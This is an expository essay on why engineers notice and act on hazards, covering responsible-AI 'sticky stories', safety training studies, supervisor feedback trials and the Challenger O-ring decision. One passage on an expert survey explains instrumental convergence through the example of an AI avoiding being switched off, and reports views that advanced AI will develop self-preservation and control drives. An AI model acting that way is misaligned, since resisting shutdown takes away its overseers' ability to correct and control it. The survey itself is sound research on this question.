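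There is a little evidence that AI developers feel more responsible when they are closer to users. In the interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a developer of healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' wellbeing, and so took a more personal view of responsibility than the others. But this was only one person, who still ultimately passed responsibility on to the users.

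### Invented stories about one's own product

If engineers can't meet the people their product could hurt, a story might serve instead. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, began by watching a technology organization try to introduce responsible AI. In about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions in 2023, they saw a governance team provide templates, training and personal coaching, which the data scientists mostly ignored. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings the governance team attended. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said there were none for this project.

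Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar news stories were partly to blame. Practitioners had heard so much about race and gender bias that they assumed they had nothing to worry about if their project involved neither. The researchers used a language model to write "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of surprising and severe harm caused by the practitioner's own product. In one, a maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing repairs to it, until the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

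The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Each participant first looked for possible harms from a current project without reading any stories, then did a similar task after reading either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones. The ordinary stories were about the same length, and a language model had written them from a simple request.

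| Stories in the second task | Minutes on first task | Minutes on second task | New categories of harm found in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

The assignment was random, so the difference in the second task is fairly good evidence that the sticky stories had an effect. Participants who read ordinary stories tended to skim them, and one asked whether they could just copy and paste a scenario. One participant in the other group, who writes code-generation software, first said its potential to harm society was very low. After reading the sticky stories, they acknowledged that the software might work less well for code not written in English.

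The five participants who already promoted responsible AI at work found about as many harms with either kind of story, though five is too few to support a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds, vivid stories are most useful for engineers who would otherwise log the frozen reading without investigating it.

Spending 17 minutes on a form is a much smaller commitment than delaying a release. A researcher was also present, the participants were thinking aloud, and some of the new categories may simply have come from the stories. Two months later, nine participants answered a follow-up survey. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter checks on their data, while the other three reported little or no change. But people who had changed nothing had less reason to reply, and the plank experiment showed how unreliable such self-reports can be.

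Nahar and colleagues also tested only a single session, so they can't show whether the effect would last if the sessions were repeated. If a company showed its engineers two alarming stories before every release, the engineers might soon start skimming them, much as the data scientists had stopped paying attention to real cases of bias in the news.

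## Training, technical knowledge and professional education

The sticky stories may have worked because practitioners had to look for hazards in their own product straight after reading them. Engineers usually learn about safety more passively, from lectures, online courses and codes of ethics. Safety knowledge does seem to matter, since it has a corrected correlation of 0.61 with safe behaviour. But teaching engineers the facts isn't always enough, because many of the developers who left passwords in plain text could have explained how to protect them.

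### Practice and lectures

Michael Burke of Tulane University and colleagues (2006) combined 95 studies of workplace safety training, covering about 21,000 workers, and sorted the courses by how much the learners had to do. The least engaging courses used lectures, videos and pamphlets. The middle group used feedback or interactive computer lessons. In the most engaging courses, learners watched someone demonstrate a task and then practised it.

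Workers learned more from more engaging safety courses and had fewer accidents, injuries and illnesses afterwards. According to *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging, although the results for how safely people worked were mixed.

Burke (2011) describes an analysis of 113 studies with 24,694 workers in 16 countries. Highly engaging training was considerably more effective than less engaging training when the hazard was severe, but about equally effective when the hazard was mild. This may be because practising for a severe hazard makes people dread it, which gives them a reason to learn. If so, practice should work well in system safety training, since the worst hazards can kill many people at once.

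Practice could also help an engineer notice faults and act on them. Suppose a tester hears in a lecture that pressure readings sometimes freeze. She can repeat this in an exam, but she may not notice a two-second freeze among a dozen changing numbers. In a practice session, an instructor could freeze the reading without warning during a simulated release test. The tester would have to spot it, decide whether to stop, and tell someone playing the release manager that she wants a delay. If she missed it, the instructor could replay the test and show her. She rarely gets such feedback on rare faults in ordinary work, but an instructor can repeat the freeze five times in an afternoon on a simulator.

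Burke's results come mostly from comparing different studies, though, and the workplaces with hands-on courses may have differed in other ways from those with lectures. Randomized trials are a better test. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2011), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, found 22 of them and concluded that training does change behaviour. In the six trials of adequate quality that measured behaviour, the median effect put the average trained worker ahead of about 86 percent of untrained workers. However, three of the six concerned office ergonomics, where the actions taught, such as adjusting a chair, are much easier than delaying a release.

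The same trials showed no sign that training reduces injuries or illness. In one of the better trials, researchers randomly assigned 201 Danish farms to receive training or not. The training was a safety inspection and a one-day course where farmers met others who had been injured. Six months later the trained farmers were behaving more safely, but their injuries hadn't clearly fallen. Most of the courses in the review were short, and two-thirds had only one session. Only four trials of adequate quality compared more engaging with less engaging training, so the case for practice still depends mainly on Burke's comparisons.

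Lectures and online courses may be enough to teach facts. *Differences in the effectiveness of three OHS training delivery methods* reports little or no difference in what people learned from classroom teaching, distance learning and e-learning. The classroom learners were more engaged and more confident in their abilities, but the study leaves open whether they applied more of their training at work.

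Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* and concluded that training doesn't prevent accidents "in the absence of other efforts". Changes to equipment worked better, especially when they protected workers without anyone having to decide to use them. For example, a fixed guard protects a machine operator more reliably than a course on keeping hands away from the blade.

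This finding is less discouraging for the training of engineers than it sounds, because engineers design the guards. If a course leads one engineer to fit guards to a whole range of machines, it could prevent injuries among thousands of operators who never took a course. Studies of operator training can't detect this benefit.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

Many professional societies try to influence engineers through a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) revised its code in 2018 for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects what developers decide.

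Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as its lead developer. They told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was built on the ACM Code of Ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other half only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 situations, most based on questions that developers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one situation, a developer could either copy data onto a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office.

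The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

The experiment had only about 50 professionals in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 15 percentage points. The researchers had also reminded the comparison group about ethics, which may have hidden some of the code's influence, and they measured only what people said they would do. Earlier experiments were mostly in business. In several of them, people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, but in others the code had no significant effect.

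In the password experiments, by contrast, a short request that named the task made a clear difference. A code of ethics that requires developers to avoid harm leaves them to work out whether their current task could cause any, and a developer who hasn't noticed a hazard won't see that the code applies.

A news story may have had more influence than the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questions had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who didn't mention it. Students weren't assigned to know about the scandal, so those who did may have been more interested in ethics, or may have recognised which answer would look bad. But the result fits the sticky stories, which also worked by describing a particular harm from a particular product.

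### What engineering students learn to care about

In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech studied whether an engineering degree makes students care more about the public. She used surveys of 326 students at four American colleges, more than half of whom attended MIT. The students answered questions every year for four years and again 18 months after graduating, according to EdTech Magazine (2013).

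Cech tracked how important the students thought it was to meet their professional and ethical responsibilities, to understand the consequences of technology, and to understand how people use machines. She also measured their "social consciousness", which included helping people in need. She found that their concern for public welfare declined during their education.

Her explanation is that engineering schools teach students to treat the technical part of a problem as the whole problem. An exam question might give a pump's pressure and ask how thick the pipe should be, without mentioning the houses next to the plant. After a few hundred such questions, a student could reasonably conclude that the houses are not an engineer's concern. According to a summary by UNC Charlotte, the students saw ethical and social issues as less central to their programmes than mathematics and science.

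It is less clear what a college can do about this. Cech calls it a "silver lining" that a programme's priorities influence its students, and recommends including ethics in purely technical courses. But students' beliefs hardly differed between the four colleges, even though some colleges emphasised social issues more than others. Perhaps what matters is how central ethics seems to the individual student, which a college can't fully control by adding a course.

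Montana State University's *Engineering a Culture of Engagement* reports a similar pattern among electrical engineering students. Final-year students saw less social value in engineering than first-years did. Unlike Cech, the researchers compared different people at each stage, so the difference may have arisen because the most idealistic students left the course.

Cech's study avoids that problem, but it followed only engineering students, and students of other subjects may also become less idealistic between 18 and 24. It also measured opinions, some of which have little to do with safety. A graduate who has lost interest in community work might still spend an afternoon trying to reproduce a frozen reading. The drop in concern about the consequences of technology is more worrying, because an engineer who thinks consequences are unimportant has little reason to look for them.

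### Working engineers and licences

Engineers disagree about how well their education prepared them. *Perspectives of Engineers on Ethical Dilemmas in the Workplace* (Bielefeldt and Canney, 2016) reports surveys of 222 engineering graduates of one large American university, in which 21 percent said their undergraduate years had prepared them poorly or not at all to recognise and deal with unethical behaviour. The paper also reports a harsher judgement from the American Society of Civil Engineers, which wrote that professional engineers thought their ethics education "did little to prepare them".

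The 21 percent may be too low, because people can't easily tell what they have failed to notice. Bielefeldt and Canney asked 504 engineers about 719 jobs they had held. For 31 percent of the jobs, the engineers said they had never faced an ethical dilemma about how their work affected people or the environment. Some of those jobs may have had no dilemmas, but Bielefeldt and Canney point out that in others the engineer may not have recognised one. Many of the engineers had volunteered for service projects in poor communities, so a typical group would probably have noticed fewer dilemmas.

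Recognising an ethical dilemma doesn't settle what to do about it. A course can teach students that some employers encourage engineers to meet their responsibilities and others deter them, but it can't control which kind they will work for. In a 1997 survey of 100 practising engineers, 70 percent had faced an ethical issue at work. About 19 percent said an employer had tried to deter them from meeting what they saw as their responsibilities, or had penalised them for doing so, while 34 percent said they had received encouragement.

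A professional licence is supposed to help by giving engineers a duty that their employer can't waive. Licensed engineers in the United States must follow a code of ethics, and a state board can take away the licence of anyone who violates it. An engineer under pressure to approve an unsafe design can then say that approving it would end her career. The risk of losing her licence gives her a personal as well as a moral reason to refuse, and lets her do so without accusing her manager of anything.

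Many American engineers never get a licence, and few software developers do. The council that writes the licensing exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. The threat of losing a licence is also remote, because a licensing board rarely hears about a dangerous design until it fails. Missouri, for example, revoked the licences of two engineers after walkways collapsed at a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people.

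Nobody seems to have measured whether licensed engineers act on hazards more often than unlicensed ones in similar jobs. A simple comparison wouldn't show whether licensing itself makes the difference, since people who get a licence may already be more conscientious, and they tend to work on bridges and buildings, where the rules are stricter.

### Knowledge of a particular hazard

General training and ethics courses may matter less than knowledge of the specific hazard. A tester who does not know that a controller can display an old reading as if it were current may see nothing wrong with a number that stays steady. Some AI researchers argue that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe and others think this far-fetched, perhaps partly because the two groups know different things.

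*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also asked how well they knew certain AI safety concepts, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that many different goals lead to the same sub-goals. For example, a system can't fetch coffee or cure a disease once it is switched off, so either goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

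Field's detailed results show that 21 percent knew the idea of instrumental convergence at least fairly well, about 16 percent knew a little, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. In his abstract, however, he writes that only 21 percent had heard of it.

Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of -0.23) or that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (-0.30). But how well they knew it was almost unrelated to whether they agreed that researchers should be concerned (0.09). Even the strongest of these correlations, -0.30, accounts for only 9 percent of the variance.

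Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, explaining the arguments should increase concern. He tested this by randomly assigning participants to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. The result is weak evidence either way, because only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes' reading is the kind of passive teaching that worked least well in Burke's analysis.

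Concern could also come first and lead people to read about AI safety. Someone who already fears that AI will escape human control has a good reason to study the subject and may make a career of it. The safety researchers in the survey mostly came from an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms much better than the other participants, and their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. There were only about ten of them, but their knowledge and views differed so much from the others' that they could produce much of the correlation by themselves.

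The questions may instead have measured which school of thought people belonged to. Instrumental convergence comes from a fairly small group of writers on advanced AI. An expert on making self-driving cars reliable might know a lot about how AI kills people without having heard the term. People can also accept the idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63 percent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

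The second and third explanations probably account for more of the pattern than the first, given how little the readings changed. Researchers could settle the question with a longer experiment. They could randomly offer some machine learning students a term-long practical course on AI hazards, and later check whether those students ran more safety tests in their own projects than students who took a different course.

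General technical expertise doesn't seem to go with greater concern. In Field's survey, experts who knew more about Markov random fields, a statistical tool, were somewhat more likely to say that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Field collected these answers before 2025, and AI has since advanced so much that many people may have changed their minds about the timing.

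### How the question affects the answer

A much larger survey seems to contradict Field's. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4 percent of the 3,718 answers the team sorted by topic named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent).

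Both results can be true, because a person can agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe without considering it the greatest worry. In Field's survey, 43 percent of the experts also agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who names a single greatest worry has to leave out all the others. A researcher might think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still write "fake news" because she had seen some recently. In an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent.

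The 3.4 percent figure for existential risk also depends on how Karanam, who did most of the sorting, defined the categories. She counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent) separately. Together with existential risk, these come to about 10 percent, nearly as much as malicious use, though a few answers may be counted twice. That is still a small minority, so Karanam is right that most AI researchers don't put extinction first, but this doesn't mean they are unconcerned about it.

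The open question may predict behaviour better. If a manager asks ten testers whether frozen readings deserve attention, all ten will probably say yes. If he asks what worries them most about the pump, perhaps one will mention frozen readings, and she is the most likely to spot the next freeze. But neither survey recorded what the researchers did. Someone who worries most about extinction might spend every working day making models faster, while a colleague who worries about fake news might be the only person on the team who tests for it.

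## How team norms form and how they drift

Teams in the same company can treat safety very differently under the same policies. One likely reason is that people learn how much priority safety really has by watching what their supervisor does when it conflicts with the schedule. If a supervisor thanks a tester for reporting a frozen pressure reading but ships the pump anyway, the whole team learns that such reports don't matter.

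### What supervisors teach their teams

In *A group-level model of safety climate* (2000), the psychologist Dov Zohar asked members of 53 work groups at one manufacturing company about their supervisors' safety practices. People in the same group largely agreed, but the groups differed. Their answers predicted how many minor injuries each group would have over the next five months, after Zohar adjusted for how risky its work was. Every group had the same company policy, so policy can't explain these differences.

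Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, compared the safety climate of whole organizations with that of the groups inside them. The organization's climate affected safety behaviour entirely through the group's climate. So if a team's climate is poor, a good company-wide climate doesn't seem to make its members behave more safely. Zohar and Luria attributed the differences between groups to supervisors' discretion, for instance over whether to delay a Friday release or cut a full test short.

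These are correlations, so a careful team might have made its supervisor more careful rather than the other way round. Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tested the direction of influence by changing what supervisors did. Researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about recent dealings with their supervisors and counted how often safety came up. Each week they gave the supervisors their individual results, which showed how they ranked safety against speed and schedules. Section managers saw the same results and used them to tell the supervisors that safety was a high priority. Supervisors of the comparison groups received no feedback.

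The supervisors who received feedback dealt with safety significantly more often, while those in the comparison groups did not change. Workers whose supervisors received feedback had fewer minor injuries, wore earplugs more often and rated the safety climate higher, and these changes lasted after the feedback ended.

This is much better evidence than a survey. The workers and their machines stayed the same, so neither personality nor equipment is a likely explanation. The fall in minor injuries could be explained by workers hiding them from a supervisor who had started asking about safety, but that wouldn't explain the earplugs. It's less clear which part of the programme worked. A supervisor whose boss sees his safety figures every week has a new incentive as well as new information, and he might go back to his old habits if the boss lost interest.

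*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) describes three interventions of this kind. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a later trial, which was randomized and used a much lighter intervention. Supervisors received only two individual feedback sessions, based on what seven to nine of their workers remembered of their latest conversation with the supervisor. The trial compared 14 teams whose supervisors received feedback with 14 whose supervisors did not. Safety climate and teamwork improved in the feedback teams, as did their scores in audits by two safety experts who didn't know which teams were which.

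Workers' questionnaire answers about their own safety behaviour were less clear, because the comparison teams' answers changed too. In slides on the trial, Zohar (2014) called this result "contrary to expectations" and blamed the project's methods. Perhaps being asked about safety made workers in both groups think about it more. The blind audits are the better measure.

Other researchers have had some success with the same approach. Kines and colleagues (2010) coached the foremen of two Danish construction gangs to talk about safety and compared those gangs with three others. Observers found that site conditions became safer for both coached gangs and did not clearly change for the others, but safety climate scores improved in only one of the coached gangs. Five gangs is a very small sample. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers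 and Steijn (2018) could list only a handful of experiments that had tried to change safety climate, three of them Zohar's.

There is fairly good evidence that supervisors can change everyday safety behaviour by talking about safety more often, but much of it comes from one research group. None of these trials studied engineers, and a team that always wears its earplugs could still ship a pump with an unexplained fault.

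### O-ring damage before 1986

A supervisor can set a norm in one conversation. Norms can also shift over years without anyone deciding to change them, and the best-known example is the gradual acceptance of damage to the space shuttle's booster seals before Challenger's last flight.

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, built in segments. At every joint, two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, had to stop burning gas from escaping. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

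In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joints between segments opened slightly under load when they should have closed, which could leave the backup ring unable to seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center objected to the design in writing, and in 1979 they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to their objections. In December 1982 NASA officially stopped counting the second ring as a full backup, which meant the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Managers at Marshall still assumed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

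Inspectors examined the boosters after each flight. The table shows some of what they found, and why the shuttle kept flying.

| Flight | Damage | How managers dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | They left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | They accepted a calculation that erosion couldn't exceed 0.090 inches, because a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
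| January 1985 | Hot gas got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far, with the joints at 53°F | They told the top-level review that the damage was acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy" |
| April 1985 | In one nozzle joint the primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the backup lost 0.032 | They blamed a weak leak test and tested later joints at higher pressure |

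The ring in the last row lost almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joints between segments. Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", a formal requirement to deal with the problem before flying again, but waived it for the next six flights and for Challenger's last flight.

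Even the leak test made the erosion more frequent. Technicians pumped air between the rings to check that they sealed, and the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded them from the flame. As the test pressure for the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Engineers at both organizations knew of this link, but they accepted damage that had once surprised them as a side effect of the test, because the higher pressure gave them more confidence that the primary ring could seal.

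By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and Mulloy cited this record the night before the launch. The record was weak evidence of safety, because 24 safe flights in a row are consistent with a loss rate of up to about 12 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Some engineers had become more worried. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, warned his vice president in a memo that a failure would mean "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but it struggled to get help from other departments. In October Boisjoly's colleague Robert Ebeling began a progress report with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the seal erosion problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, why he wanted the problem closed, he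 answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at the launch site in Florida the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed because rubber hardens in the cold. Boisjoly compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't recovered after ten minutes.

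At about 8:45 that evening, Thiokol and NASA began a teleconference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard that George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later said the remark was out of context and that he had been objecting to setting a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

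Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the soot from the January 1985 flight. Both stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided in favour of launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of the launch and that nobody had polled the engineers.

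When the teleconference resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. The next morning, hot gas burned through a booster joint, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

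Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The shuttle had never flown with its joints below 53°F, so neither side could prove its case. With the burden reversed, a lack of evidence that would normally have been a reason to wait became a reason to launch.

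The engineers also had better evidence than they used. The people on the call were comparing only flights with damage. Marshall's side pointed out that soot had got past a ring at 75°F as well as at 53°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter. Across all flights, three of the 20 with joints at 66°F or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after the accident, but a chart of every flight might have persuaded even a sceptical manager.

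### Gradual acceptance or a knowing trade

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the records of the case and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She called what she found the normalization of deviance, a concept that Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, have applied to AI. In her account, the people working on the boosters repeated the same five steps for years:

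1. They saw a sign of danger, such as the erosion in February 1984.
2. They officially acknowledged it, in this case by filing a problem report.
3. They studied the evidence and calculated that a damaged ring would still seal.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back safely.

They then judged the damage on each new flight against the damage they had already accepted, instead of against the original design, which allowed none. Eventually they stopped thinking of erosion as abnormal. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, found after the accident that the booster project hadn't been logging it as an anomaly.

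Vaughan also argued that people took the schedule for granted and that each layer of management passed a shorter summary to the one above. On the night before the launch, Marshall's managers asked for numbers, as they always did, and Boisjoly had to admit he couldn't quantify his concern. In Vaughan's view, nobody had to break a rule or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives for the launch to go ahead. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, explains why this kind of error is hard to eliminate. People can work together only because they treat most new events as examples of something familiar, and the same habit is at work when they mistake a warning for routine.

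The rival view is that managers understood the danger and put the schedule or the contract ahead of safety. The commission came close to this view when it concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol's original booster contract was worth an estimated $800 million, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor if the seals weren't fixed.

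Until January 1986, even the engineers who worried most about the seals accepted some damage, which suggests that the norm had drifted, not that managers privately believed the joint was dangerous and gambled on it. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying at temperatures the shuttle had already experienced. Russell, who served on the task force, said that the engineers had agreed to keep flying after the damage of April 1985. Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol also counts against a knowing gamble, because a manager determined to launch would hardly have offered the contractor a veto. NASA had called off a launch that same day because of crosswinds, so its managers were willing to delay for a danger they recognised.

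Other evidence favours the rival view. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and his boss phoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. They didn't mention the two-hour argument about whether the seals would hold. Mulloy later told the commission that the seals were a matter for his level of management and had been settled there. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, replied that if he had just argued with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least tell the pilot.

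The two sides also disagree about whether anyone broke a rule. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued that night that the booster was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel. McDonald called this reading "asinine" because the fuel would stay warm overnight even if the outside of the booster froze.

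Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on accidents, objected in 1999 that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. He thought the launch went ahead because managers overruled engineers, which can be explained without a theory of culture. Vaughan's account is also hard to disprove because she treats production pressure as part of the culture, so a manager who rushes a launch because of the schedule fits her account as well as Perrow's. Both accounts depend heavily on testimony from people who had reason to say they hadn't known the danger.

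Vaughan's account seems right about the years before 1986, when engineers and managers, in written reviews, accepted more and more damage. It is less convincing about the night before the launch. By then Thiokol's engineers had said that they no longer saw the risk as normal. Their managers changed the recommendation within half an hour, with little new data, after a customer complained. Pressure is a simpler explanation for this, although it might not have been enough without the years of accepted erosion that made the warning look weak.

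The two explanations imply different remedies. A team that has drifted needs someone to compare the current damage with the original design, ideally an outsider who hasn't got used to the damage. This comparison would do little for a team whose managers already understand the danger and have decided to accept it.

### Culture and power

After an accident, investigators now often recommend a better safety culture. Silbey counted more than 2,250 articles that used the phrase between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade and none before 1980. She argues that engineers and managers usually treat culture as a tool that a company can measure with a questionnaire and then install. To sociologists, culture is the whole set of meanings and habits that people continually remake as they work together, so nobody can install it. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) also warn that narrowing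 culture to "safety culture" risks losing the rigour of the original concept.

Silbey mainly objects that talk of safety culture hides differences in power. People who use the term assume that everyone in a company wants the same thing, although managers may gain from a risk that falls on others, and they often focus on the attitudes of the people with the least authority. BP, for instance, named tired workers as a root cause of the Texas City explosion, while its own policy was to meet production needs with routine overtime instead of hiring. The people lowest in the hierarchy also often have the critical information but can't get their superiors to believe it.

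Challenger fits this objection well. Boisjoly and Thompson had the right attitude but lacked the authority to stop the launch, so a course on safety culture would not have helped them that night.

Researchers who measure climate can reply that they aren't blaming workers, since their questionnaires mostly cover managers' priorities. Zohar's experiments are a stronger answer, because they changed the behaviour of supervisors, who have some power, and the workers' behaviour then changed too. Weekly feedback got more people to wear earplugs, which shouldn't have happened if culture were as impossible to engineer as Silbey suggests.

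But the experiments don't refute her point about power. In the 2002 trial, the supervisors' bosses had agreed to make safety a priority and were checking the figures. Nobody has tested what feedback does when senior managers want the product shipped, which is roughly the situation Lund faced when Mason told him to change hats.

Silbey thinks safety depends on groups strong enough to oppose management, such as unions, regulators and insurers. The Challenger case gives some support to this, because Thiokol had that strength. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, so the company could have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation. But four managers made the decision, and the engineers who wanted to stop the launch had no vote.

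## Who speaks up about a hazard, and who is heard

The Thiokol engineers who objected to launching Challenger had noticed the hazard, decided it was serious and told the people in charge, but the launch went ahead. Speaking up is only one step between a hazard and a safer decision. An engineer has to notice a problem, such as a pressure reading that has stopped changing, judge that it is worth raising, tell someone, and get that person to deal with it. If nobody does, she can drop the matter or take it outside the company.

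Failures at these steps have different causes, though they look alike from the outside because the pump ships every time. Training may help a tester who missed the freeze, but it does little for one who saw it and kept quiet because she was afraid of her manager, or who told him and got no answer.

### From noticing a hazard to mentioning it

The plank experiments can distinguish people who saw no danger from people who saw one but kept quiet. Participants believed they were testing creative uses for wood. In the final version, they read that a plank could hold only 30 kg, although it could hold at least 125 kg. A research assistant asked them to lay it across some chairs as a footbridge and then said they would walk across it, so participants could prevent an accident only by speaking up.

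When Noort and colleagues ran this version with 75 people, 82 percent thought the plank could break and 68 percent said they were concerned, but only 35 percent were concerned and spoke up. Another 9 percent spoke up although they said they weren't concerned. The largest drop was therefore between being concerned and speaking up.

In *The sounds of safety silence*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) repeated the experiment with 392 people, mostly students. The table compares it with the two earlier experiments that measured concern.

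| Experiment | Concerned | Concerned people who spoke up |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant sits on the plank (2019) | 28 of 68 | 12 of 28 |
| Assistant walks on the plank (2019) | 51 of 75 | 26 of 51 |
| Assistant walks on the plank (2021) | 309 of 392 | 155 of 309 |

Making the plank look more dangerous worried many more people, but about half of the worried ones still said nothing. The 2021 experiment also had some participants first describe the hazards in a photograph of a man crossing a busy street while on his phone. They were more likely to worry about the plank afterwards, but the exercise had no direct effect on how much they said about safety. If engineers respond similarly, a vivid hazard briefing will worry more of them, but many of those who worry will not speak up.

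Fear seems to explain part of the silence. In the 2019 experiment, concerned people who kept quiet were more afraid than those who spoke up of looking like a troublemaker, offending the assistant or making a mistake. They were also less likely to think they knew something the assistant didn't. In *Silence that may kill* (2012), 1,751 aircrew members said they had stayed silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up, mainly because they feared damaging relationships or being punished, or because of operational pressure.

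The participants in the plank study had very little to lose, since their whole payment was £5 and they would probably never see the assistant again, whereas an engineer's manager decides her salary. But an engineer has days to think about a frozen reading and can raise it privately, while the participants had a minute or two.

### What a few words from the person in charge can do

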